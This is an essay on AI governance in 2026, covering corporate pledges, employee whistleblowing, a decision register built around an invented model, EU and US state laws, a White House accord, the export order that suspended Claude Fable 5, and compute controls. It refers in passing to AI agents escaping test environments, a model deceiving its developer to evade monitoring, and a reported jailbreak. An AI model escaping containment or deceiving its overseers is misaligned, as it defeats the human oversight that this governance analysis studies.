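A company that pledges stock to charity still has an interest in a high share price. Anthropic has pledged at least 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*. At a valuation of $1.1 trillion, 5% is worth $55 billion. If a delay reduced Anthropic's value by a tenth, the fund would lose $5.5 billion, and an executive could sincerely argue that the delay was hurting good causes.

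Employees with valuable shares might also help the founders overrule the trust. NPR reports that dissolving it requires all seven founders to agree and a majority vote of the voting shareholders. If the founders' 50.1% counts towards that majority, they would not need the employees' votes. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School spoke of the two groups allying against the trustees, which suggests that the 50.1% does not count, or at least is not enough by itself.

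### Can employees speak up?

Employees often know about a problem before the board does. In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper revealed that OpenAI had been asking departing staff to sign lifelong promises not to criticise it. Those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Altman apologised, and the company released former employees from the promises. That July, one of Anthropic's founders acknowledged that some of its severance agreements had contained similar terms and said Anthropic would not enforce them against people who raised safety concerns.

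In June 2024, 13 people, most of them current or former OpenAI staff, published an open letter accusing AI companies of retaliating against people who spoke out about safety, as The Verge's *Former OpenAI employees say whistleblower protection on AI safety is not enough* reported. The signatories asked for an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and independent experts.

Since January 2026, California has required large frontier developers to provide an anonymous channel for reporting catastrophic risks and to share those reports with officers and directors at least once a quarter. Developers also may not punish employees for reporting such risks, but this protection covers only those whose work involves assessing or managing critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who notices strange network traffic may have to rely on more general laws, which mainly protect reports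 of illegal conduct.

Staff also can't use a reporting channel if they don't know how it works. In its response to a Future of Life Institute survey (2025), Anthropic indicated that it had a whistleblowing policy but had not published it, and said it expected to share more soon.

Some employees criticise their company openly. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, Evan Hubinger, who leads work on testing alignment at Anthropic, said in September 2026 that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. He kept his job. One senior researcher's experience is encouraging, but it is weak evidence of what would happen to a junior employee who revealed an unpublished test result.

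### The letter of July 2026

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies published the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). By 2 August it had 1,324 signatures, according to Willison (2026). The signatories warned that AI could soon automate AI research and that progress might then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

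Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, stressed that the signatories wanted the ability to slow down later, not a slowdown at that time. This let people with quite different views sign. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but signed because he preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis.

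The signatories included several of the most senior people in the industry:

- Dario Amodei and four other co-founders of Anthropic
- Jakub Pachocki and Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief scientist and chief research officer
- Shengjia Zhao, the chief scientist of Meta's AI laboratory
- Anca Dragan, who leads AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind

Gold (2026) reports in *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* that OpenAI and Anthropic supported the request, while Meta declined to comment. Metz and Ghaffary report in *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt* that Google said only that it was committed to developing AI safely.

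The letter did little to hold managers to account, because many of the most powerful managers had signed it. The signatories made demands of Washington but not of the companies' own boards, and none of them promised to refuse any work. Altman said the same day that companies might have to pace AI development, but he was also reacting to the Hugging Face attack, which he called the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), so it is hard to tell how much the letter influenced him.

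It probably did more by showing employees how many of their colleagues and competitors shared their worries. Staff at Google and OpenAI had done the same earlier in 2026 with a letter urging limits on military AI. They argued that pressure on each company worked only if "none of us know where the others stand", according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. Employees have much more power when they threaten to leave together, as OpenAI's staff showed in 2023, but they used that power to bring back a chief executive.

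### A governance map and a decision register

Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that companies publish two documents. A governance map would show who holds each power, who can override them and who must be told about an override. A decision register would record, before the company acts on an important decision, who supplied the evidence, who objected, who decided and whether the company could still reverse it. The company would later add the outcome.

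Outsiders can already work out some of who decides what. For example, Stokel-Walker reports that Altman or someone he designates decides whether an OpenAI model is safe enough to release. A map of who decides what would be most useful for showing what outsiders can't work out, such as what happens when Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer disagree.

The register is more ambitious. The table shows an entry for Heron, an invented Tern model with worrying hacking abilities.

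| Item | Public summary | Confidential record |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | Release Heron to all customers on 14 March | The exact version of the model |
| Who decided | Ana Reyes, chief executive | The same |
| Evidence | 40 tests; an outside laboratory repeated 12 | Four alarming results; staff see a 30% chance that Heron has crossed the danger threshold |
| Objection | On 6 March, someone asked for a one-month delay; Reyes refused on 13 March | The head of testing asked; a customer contract promises Heron by 31 March |
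| Stop | Tern can cut off access within an hour; an observer watched a rehearsal on 2 March | The first attempt took three hours |
| Withheld | Test results, for 12 months, for security reasons | Full results |
| Review | Due on 12 June | Open questions for the reviewers |

The public summary would show that Reyes released Heron over an objection made eight days earlier. If criminals later used the model in an attack, she couldn't claim that nobody had warned her. But readers would not know about the 30% estimate or the customer contract, so they could not judge whether she had a good reason to refuse the delay. They might take the dispute for an ordinary technical disagreement.

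The contract may have been the more important decision. If Tern's head of sales signed it in November, the register should have a separate entry for it, and Heron's entry should refer to that entry. But someone has to choose which earlier decisions to record, and managers could leave out the embarrassing ones.

Rosenbacke and colleagues also want an independent supervisor to read the confidential record. No AI company has a supervisor with the powers they describe, yet they ask companies to start publishing now. Until such a supervisor exists, nobody outside the company could check the summary against the full record. Three of the four researchers disclose that they work on tools for this kind of decision review, so they have an interest in companies adopting the idea.

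Company lawyers will probably object that shareholders could use the register in court. But Blue Bell's directors got into trouble partly because their minutes contained so little. A good record can protect a director whose reasonable decision turned out badly, but it can also make people too cautious. Rosenbacke and colleagues compare this to a surgeon who keeps his death rate low by refusing the sickest patients. They suggest that reviewers judge how someone made a decision instead of how it turned out.

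Tern's board could make the register useful without waiting for an outside supervisor by requiring the safety committee to read the confidential record at least three days before every major release. Under that rule, the committee would have learned about the 30% estimate and the customer contract in time to ask the board to delay Heron.

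## What governments can demand, delay or stop

If Tern's board releases Heron after its safety committee asks for a delay, only a government or a court can still hold the model back. In December 2026 the European Commission could make Tern withdraw Heron, and California could fine the company for breaking its own safety framework. The American government had already forced Anthropic to switch off its best models in a single evening.

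### Five things a government can compel

| Power | Legal basis | Trigger | Penalty | Use by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demand disclosure | EU AI Act; California's SB 53; New York's RAISE Act from January 2027 | A request from the Commission; a new model; a serious incident | EU: up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. California: up to $1 million per violation. New York: up to $1 million, then $3 million | The Commission has sent several rounds of questions |
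| Inspect or audit | EU AI Act | The company's answers leave gaps, or officials suspect a serious risk | The EU fine | No |
| Change a safety process | EU AI Act; SB 53, which holds a company to its own framework | A serious risk; a breach of the framework | The same fines | Not by the Commission |
| Restrict or withdraw a model | EU AI Act; American export and procurement law | A serious risk; a claimed threat to national security | The EU fine; fines or prison for breaking export law; lost contracts | Washington has used both laws against Anthropic |
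| Limit compute | American export law | The sale of advanced chips to restricted countries | Fines or prison | Since 2022, against foreign buyers |

Delaware and California have further powers over OpenAI, but only because it began as a charity.

### Europe asks questions

The EU AI Act covers general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. Its strictest rules apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has this risk once its training has used more than 10²⁵ calculations. The developer must then assess and reduce the risks, test the model, protect it from theft and report serious incidents.

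The European Commission enforces these rules through its AI Office. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine their developers (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). On 11 September, when asked about OpenAI's agents, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

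So far the AI Office has only asked questions. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. On 6 November it also asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been and which had happened in Europe. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Commissioner Henna Virkkunen admitted that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies sometimes did not know what their agents were doing, which limits what any reporting duty can achieve.

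The European Commission received replies from OpenAI and Anthropic on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*. In December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or in January. The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing the replies.

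The companies may be able to argue that the Act does not apply. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* explains that the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, though not testing in real-world conditions, and that specialists therefore doubt it covers the summer's incidents. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said the Commission will not apply the rules during testing, but that they become applicable if a model gets out of its test environment and affects the European market.

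The Commission's argument is reasonable, because the Act requires developers to assess risks from developing a model as well as from selling it. But "real-world conditions" most naturally describes a planned test, not one that went wrong, so a court may have to decide. Even if the Commission wins, it would have power over an unreleased model only after the model had caused trouble outside the company. If Tern's staff used Heron internally for six months without incident, the AI Office would have little basis to intervene.

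The fine may also be too small to change a decision. Anthropic took in about $33 billion in the first nine months of 2026. If its fourth quarter matched its third, its revenue for the year would be about $50 billion, and the maximum fine would be $1.5 billion. Losing a quarter of its revenue for three months would cost it $4.2 billion, so a company that compared only these two sums would release the model and pay the fine. The power to withdraw a model therefore matters more than the fine, but the Commission has not used it yet.

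### What the American states require

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations. These companies must publish a safety framework and follow it, and publish a report with each new frontier model. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if somebody's life is in immediate danger.

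SB 53 covers more of what happens inside a company than most AI laws do. The framework it requires must address catastrophic risks from the company's internal use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. The company must also send the state a summary of its assessments of those risks, normally every three months. These summaries are confidential, so they help officials more than the public.

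The definition of an incident is much narrower. Losing control of a model counts only if it causes death or injury. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, so OpenAI would have had to report a similar attack only if it met another part of the definition. One part covers a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's lawyers could dispute whether an attack met each of these conditions. California's lawsuit over the attack relies on more general laws.

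A company that breaks its own framework can also be fined, which gives legal force to promises that used to be voluntary. The risk of a fine also gives companies a reason to promise less, since a weak commitment, such as Anthropic's to "strongly consider" a pause, is hard to break.

New York's RAISE Act takes a similar approach from 1 January 2027. It gives companies 72 hours to report a safety incident and creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee them. The version lawmakers passed in June 2025 would have banned companies from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Before signing the act, Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that removed the ban and cut the fines by 90%.

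Two California bills dealt with who checks the companies. SB 813, as introduced in 2025, proposed that the attorney general license private bodies to certify models, and that certified developers get a defence against some lawsuits over injuries. AB 1405 proposed a public register of AI auditors and rules for their conduct. The legislative session for both bills ended on 31 August 2026, and the governor had until 30 September to sign what it had passed. A company has reason to plan around either bill only if it can confirm that the governor signed it. Illinois has its own frontier measure, SB 315. Another state law adds most when it requires something that SB 53 does not, such as an independent audit.

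SB 813's bargain deserves some suspicion because developers could choose among competing certifiers, and a certifier that failed too many models would lose customers. Rating agencies had the same incentive when they approved bad mortgage bonds before 2008. A register such as the one in AB 1405 would make dishonest auditors easier to identify, but someone other than the developer would still need to choose the auditor.

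Tern's figures show how far the fines are from deterring a large company. Suppose the safeguards in its framework would delay Heron by a month and cost $300 million in sales. Let p be the chance that the state catches Tern skipping them, and F the fine. Tern saves money by waiting only if:

p × F > $300 million

If p, the chance of a fine, is one half, then F, the fine, has to exceed $600 million for waiting to be cheaper than breaking the law. California can fine a company at most $1 million per violation, which Anthropic earned about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. If Tern had annual revenue of $30 billion, the EU could fine it $900 million, and waiting would be cheaper. This calculation leaves out bad publicity and the chance that a violation would help people who later sued Tern for damages, both of which may worry its managers more than the fine.

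Courts could also block the state laws. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It fills one page, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), and asks each company for four layers of control:

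1. Staff monitor models during training and deployment for dangerous abilities, and prevent them from hacking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and fixes what doesn't.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent board committee receives reports from the internal team and the auditor, and makes sure that the company solves the problems they find.

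*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary. It has no common auditor or agreed testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, and the companies will meet to work out standards among themselves. A company could satisfy the accord by picking its own auditor, writing the auditor's instructions and keeping the report confidential, so that no one outside learns anything.

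The board committee is the most useful part of the accord because it requires someone above the managers to ask for the auditor's report. OpenAI and Anthropic already had safety committees, so the accord adds more at SpaceX, where responsibility for xAI's models is unclear. The accord could also gain some legal force indirectly, because shareholders can sue a listed company that falsely tells them it follows the accord.

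By the middle of 2027, outsiders should be able to see that each company has named its auditor and its committee, and that at least one committee has reported a problem the auditor found. If all six report that everything works, the audits are probably too lenient.

### Which powers reach inside the company

| Instrument | Training and internal use | Release | Division of compute |
|---|---|---|---|
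| EU AI Act | Partly: developers must assess risks from development, but most research before release is exempt | Yes, up to withdrawal | No |
| SB 53 | Yes, through the framework and the regular summaries | Reports, but no power to block | No |
| RAISE Act | Mostly through documents, as in California | Reports, but no power to block | No |
| White House accord | Yes, but voluntary | Yes, but voluntary | No |
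| Export order of June 2026 | Yes: Anthropic's foreign employees lost access | Yes | No |
| Pentagon designation | No | Restricts who may use the model | No |

None of these instruments covers the last column. The EU can ask how much compute a developer used to train a model, but not how much it gave its safety researchers. Keeping a promise like OpenAI's 20% for safety research is still entirely up to the company. A simple law could change this by requiring large developers to publish the percentage of compute they give to safety research each year, signed by an auditor, without prescribing what it should be.

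### The order that switched off Fable 5

On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department ordering it to suspend access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. The two were the same model with different safeguards. Fable was open to the public, while Anthropic gave Mythos, which has some safeguards removed, only to selected users.

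The order directly caused the suspension of Fable 5. It covered only foreigners, but Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the company had to disable both Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every customer to be sure of complying. American export law can treat giving a foreigner access to controlled technology as an export, even if that person is in the United States. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* called the order the first known American use of export controls against a specific frontier model.

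Officials believed somebody had found a jailbreak, a way to get round Fable's safeguards and use its hacking abilities. Gold (2026), in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*, reports that Amazon tipped them off. Amazon is Anthropic's investor, supplier and competitor. It may have acted out of ordinary caution, and nothing public suggests otherwise, but a government should itself test a claim from a company with so many interests before it switches anything off.

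Anthropic objected to the evidence. It had received only a spoken description of the problem, which seemed to consist of asking Fable to read some code and fix its flaws. The company argued that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same minor flaws. It also warned that no developer could release a new model if every narrow jailbreak justified a recall. The government did not publish its evidence, so outsiders can't tell whether officials saw a danger that Anthropic was playing down.

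On 26 June the Commerce Department let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to some trusted American organisations, and on 30 June it lifted the export controls altogether. CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* quotes Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, as writing that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. No American statute requires a developer to get such approval before releasing a model.

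The order also made informal requests harder to refuse. That month the White House asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved partners. The request had no legal force, but OpenAI had just seen what could happen to a company that received an order, and it delayed the model's full public launch. Sam Altman said he did not mind extensive safety tests but disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers".

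Anthropic had just lost its best product, but it still said the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a legal process that was transparent, fair, clear and based on technical facts. In Anthropic's view, the June order met none of those conditions. The government has not explained its reasons, so the complaint about transparency is hard to dispute.

### The Pentagon wanted fewer restrictions

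The other dispute began because Anthropic would not let the armed forces use Claude for everything they wanted. They had used it since March 2025 under a special policy. In September 2025 the Pentagon insisted on "all lawful uses", according to Anthropic's court petition, summarised in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. Anthropic agreed to drop every restriction except its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous lethal weapons.

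On 27 February 2026 Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called the company a supply-chain risk. Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* notes that this label had historically been used for foreign adversaries. In March the Defense Department sent Anthropic two formal letters, each under a different law, so the company had to fight them in two courts.

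| | Federal court in San Francisco | Appeals court in Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | 10 U.S.C. § 3252, on defence contracts | 41 U.S.C. § 4713, on federal procurement |
| Ruling | 27 August 2026, largely for Anthropic | 25 September 2026, two to one for the Pentagon |
| Main reason | The government was punishing Anthropic for criticising it in public | The Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would restrict Claude |
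| Status | The judge struck the designation down | The designation stands; Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case |

The San Francisco judge, Rita Lin, found the designation "illegal and baseless" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). She cited public statements by Trump and Hegseth and an internal memo that raised Anthropic's risk level because the company had talked to the press. The appeals judges said they did not dispute her conclusions but were applying a different law, under which the case depended on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (ETV Bharat, 2026, *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*). Two of the three judges found it sufficient that Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude.

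The government opposed a rehearing on 18 November, according to *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case, since it had reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018.

While the designation stands, military contractors can't use Claude in their work for the department, but the ruling does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the government. Anthropic's own Pentagon contract was worth up to $200 million, about a day's revenue in late 2026. The company was much more worried about other customers. It had warned the court that the designation could cost it billions of dollars (Outlook Business, *Anthropic Wins Court Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting Over AI Safety*). In its prospectus,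 it warns that customers may delay purchases or demand extra protections (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

Within four months, one part of the American government punished Anthropic for restrictions it would not remove, and another switched off its models because their restrictions might not be strong enough. The two demands are compatible in theory, since a government may want a powerful tool for its own soldiers and nobody else, but one pushes a company to loosen its restrictions and the other to tighten them. The Pentagon used its power to push a cautious company towards wider use, whereas people who want the state to decide about dangerous models usually expect it to slow a reckless company down.

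The appeals court's reasoning could affect other developers, because every frontier model refuses some tasks. A company that sells to the armed forces now has a reason to keep its published restrictions vague, or to put them in a contract it can renegotiate rather than in the model itself. The Pentagon may choose its suppliers, and Judge Lin's ruling left it free to replace Claude. A government lawyer had told her that the Pentagon expected to finish doing so by 30 September. The designation raised legal questions that a simple change of supplier mostly would not have, because it also pressed other companies to drop Anthropic.

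### Controlling AI through its chips

Governments could also act before a model exists by monitoring or limiting compute. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Sastry, Heim and colleagues set out the main proposals and argue that compute is easier to govern than data or ideas for four reasons. Large data centres are hard to hide. Governments can deny somebody chips, but they can't easily take back an algorithm once it has spread. Officials can count chips and calculations. Only a few companies make the most advanced chips and the machines that produce them.

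They describe three things a government could do with this.

- **Monitor.** Cloud companies and developers would report very large training runs, and an international register would record who owns advanced chips.
- **Allocate.** A government could subsidise compute for academics or safety researchers, or slow some kinds of development by giving them less.
- **Enforce.** It could refuse chips to people who break the rules. More speculatively, chips could limit how many others they connect to, or a risky training run could need digital approval from several parties.

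Governments have adopted parts of the first two. The EU, California and New York use training compute to decide which companies have duties. President Biden's 2023 executive order required companies to report training runs above 10²⁶ calculations, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. California's SB 53 also set up a group to design CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers. The American restrictions on selling chips to China are the strongest form of access control in use, but they are meant to hold back a rival country. Trump loosened them in December 2025, when he agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25% of the revenue. No government limits how much compute a domestic company may use for a training run, and none requires several parties to approve one.

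A fixed threshold also catches more runs every year. An H100 chip can do about 10¹⁵ calculations a second, of which a training run might use 40%. The time that 100,000 of them need to reach California's threshold is:

10²⁶ / (100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days

All the chips OpenAI had at the end of 2025, equivalent to about 1.7 million H100s, could have reached the threshold of 10²⁶ calculations in 41 hours. A government can raise the threshold, but better methods also let developers build the same model with less compute. If methods improve threefold a year, a model that needs 10²⁶ calculations today will need about a ninth as many in two years and fall below the threshold.

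Sastry, Heim and colleagues acknowledge this problem and warn that monitoring compute could expose trade secrets, invade privacy and concentrate power in whoever controls the chips. They recommend leaving small-scale computing alone. Compute thresholds are therefore better for choosing which companies to examine closely than for judging whether a particular model is safe.

Monitoring compute would be most useful for checking an agreement to slow down, since embedded evaluators report too slowly for that. Someone who can see the power use and chip-hours of every large data centre can notice a major training run within days, without reading any code. They would still have to distinguish it from experiments and work for customers.

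### Should the public decide?

The argument for public decisions is that most of the damage from a bad release falls on people who have no vote in the company. In the earlier example of a model with a 30% chance of being dangerous, releasing it at once earned Tern $300 million and caused $1.5 billion of expected harm. Lawsuits after an accident can make a company pay for part of the harm. But Anthropic concedes in its prospectus, in a passage Nolan quotes, that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI accident. A company can't pay more than it owns, so the threat of a lawsuit is a weaker deterrent against the worst accidents.

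Critics reply that officials know less than the companies, and the June order gives that criticism some support if Anthropic's account of the evidence is right. But governments can narrow the gap. Anthropic had asked the American government and Britain's AI Security Institute to test Fable's safeguards before the launch, so officials can do some of this work. An agency that paid its own testers well enough to keep them would make fewer mistakes than one that relies on a tip from Amazon.

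Capture, in which an industry gains control over its regulator, is harder to fix, because better testers do not help if companies decide what counts as passing. New York's governor removed the ban on dangerous releases from the RAISE Act, and the six companies that signed the White House accord will write its standards.

Some people who would otherwise favour strong rules worry that governments would misuse them for political ends. Judge Lin found that the government had used a national security power to punish a critic. Requiring a licence to release models would make such punishment much easier, because a hostile official could block a release just by leaving the application unanswered.

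How much these objections matter depends on whether an authority blocks the right models. Suppose companies propose 20 releases, one of which would cause $8 billion in damage. Blocking any model costs $0.5 billion in delay, and blocking the dangerous one prevents the damage. The table compares three invented authorities.

| Authority | Chance of blocking the dangerous model | Chance of blocking each safe one | Damage prevented | Cost of delay | Net benefit |
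|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competent | 60% | 10% | $4.8 billion | $1.25 billion | $3.55 billion |
| Guessing | 10% | 10% | $0.8 billion | $1 billion | −$0.2 billion |
| Political | 10% | 30% | $0.8 billion | $2.9 billion | −$2.1 billion |

The competent authority is well worth having even though it misses the dangerous model 40% of the time. The political authority blocks three times as many safe models and protects hardly anybody. If the dangerous model would do $80 billion of damage, the benefits of all three authorities exceed their costs. This is why people will accept even a poor regulator if they expect catastrophes, but not if they expect ordinary accidents.

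The objection politicians raise most is foreign competition. A national rule solves part of the problem of pausing alone, because a company's domestic rivals have to wait too. The EU's rules also apply to any company that sells in Europe, wherever it is based. But an American delay does not bind a Chinese laboratory, which may gain customers or military advantages from it. Still, as with two companies, one country's caution makes the world more dangerous only if the other responds with enough recklessness to outweigh it. Nobody has shown that this would happen, and a delay of a few weeks seems unlikely to cause it.

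The strongest case is for a narrow power with procedures that make misuse difficult. In Heron's case, Tern might have to tell the authority that its staff see a 30% chance of dangerous hacking abilities. The authority would have 14 days to run its own tests, and if it did nothing in that time, Tern could release the model. It could order a delay of up to 60 days, but would have to give Tern written technical reasons at once and publish them without anything that would help attackers. Tern could appeal to a court that must rule within two weeks, and the authority could not consider what Tern's managers had said about the government. The same law should forbid officials to penalise Tern for keeping a safety restriction. Otherwise, the Pentagon could use a contract to undo what the authority had required.
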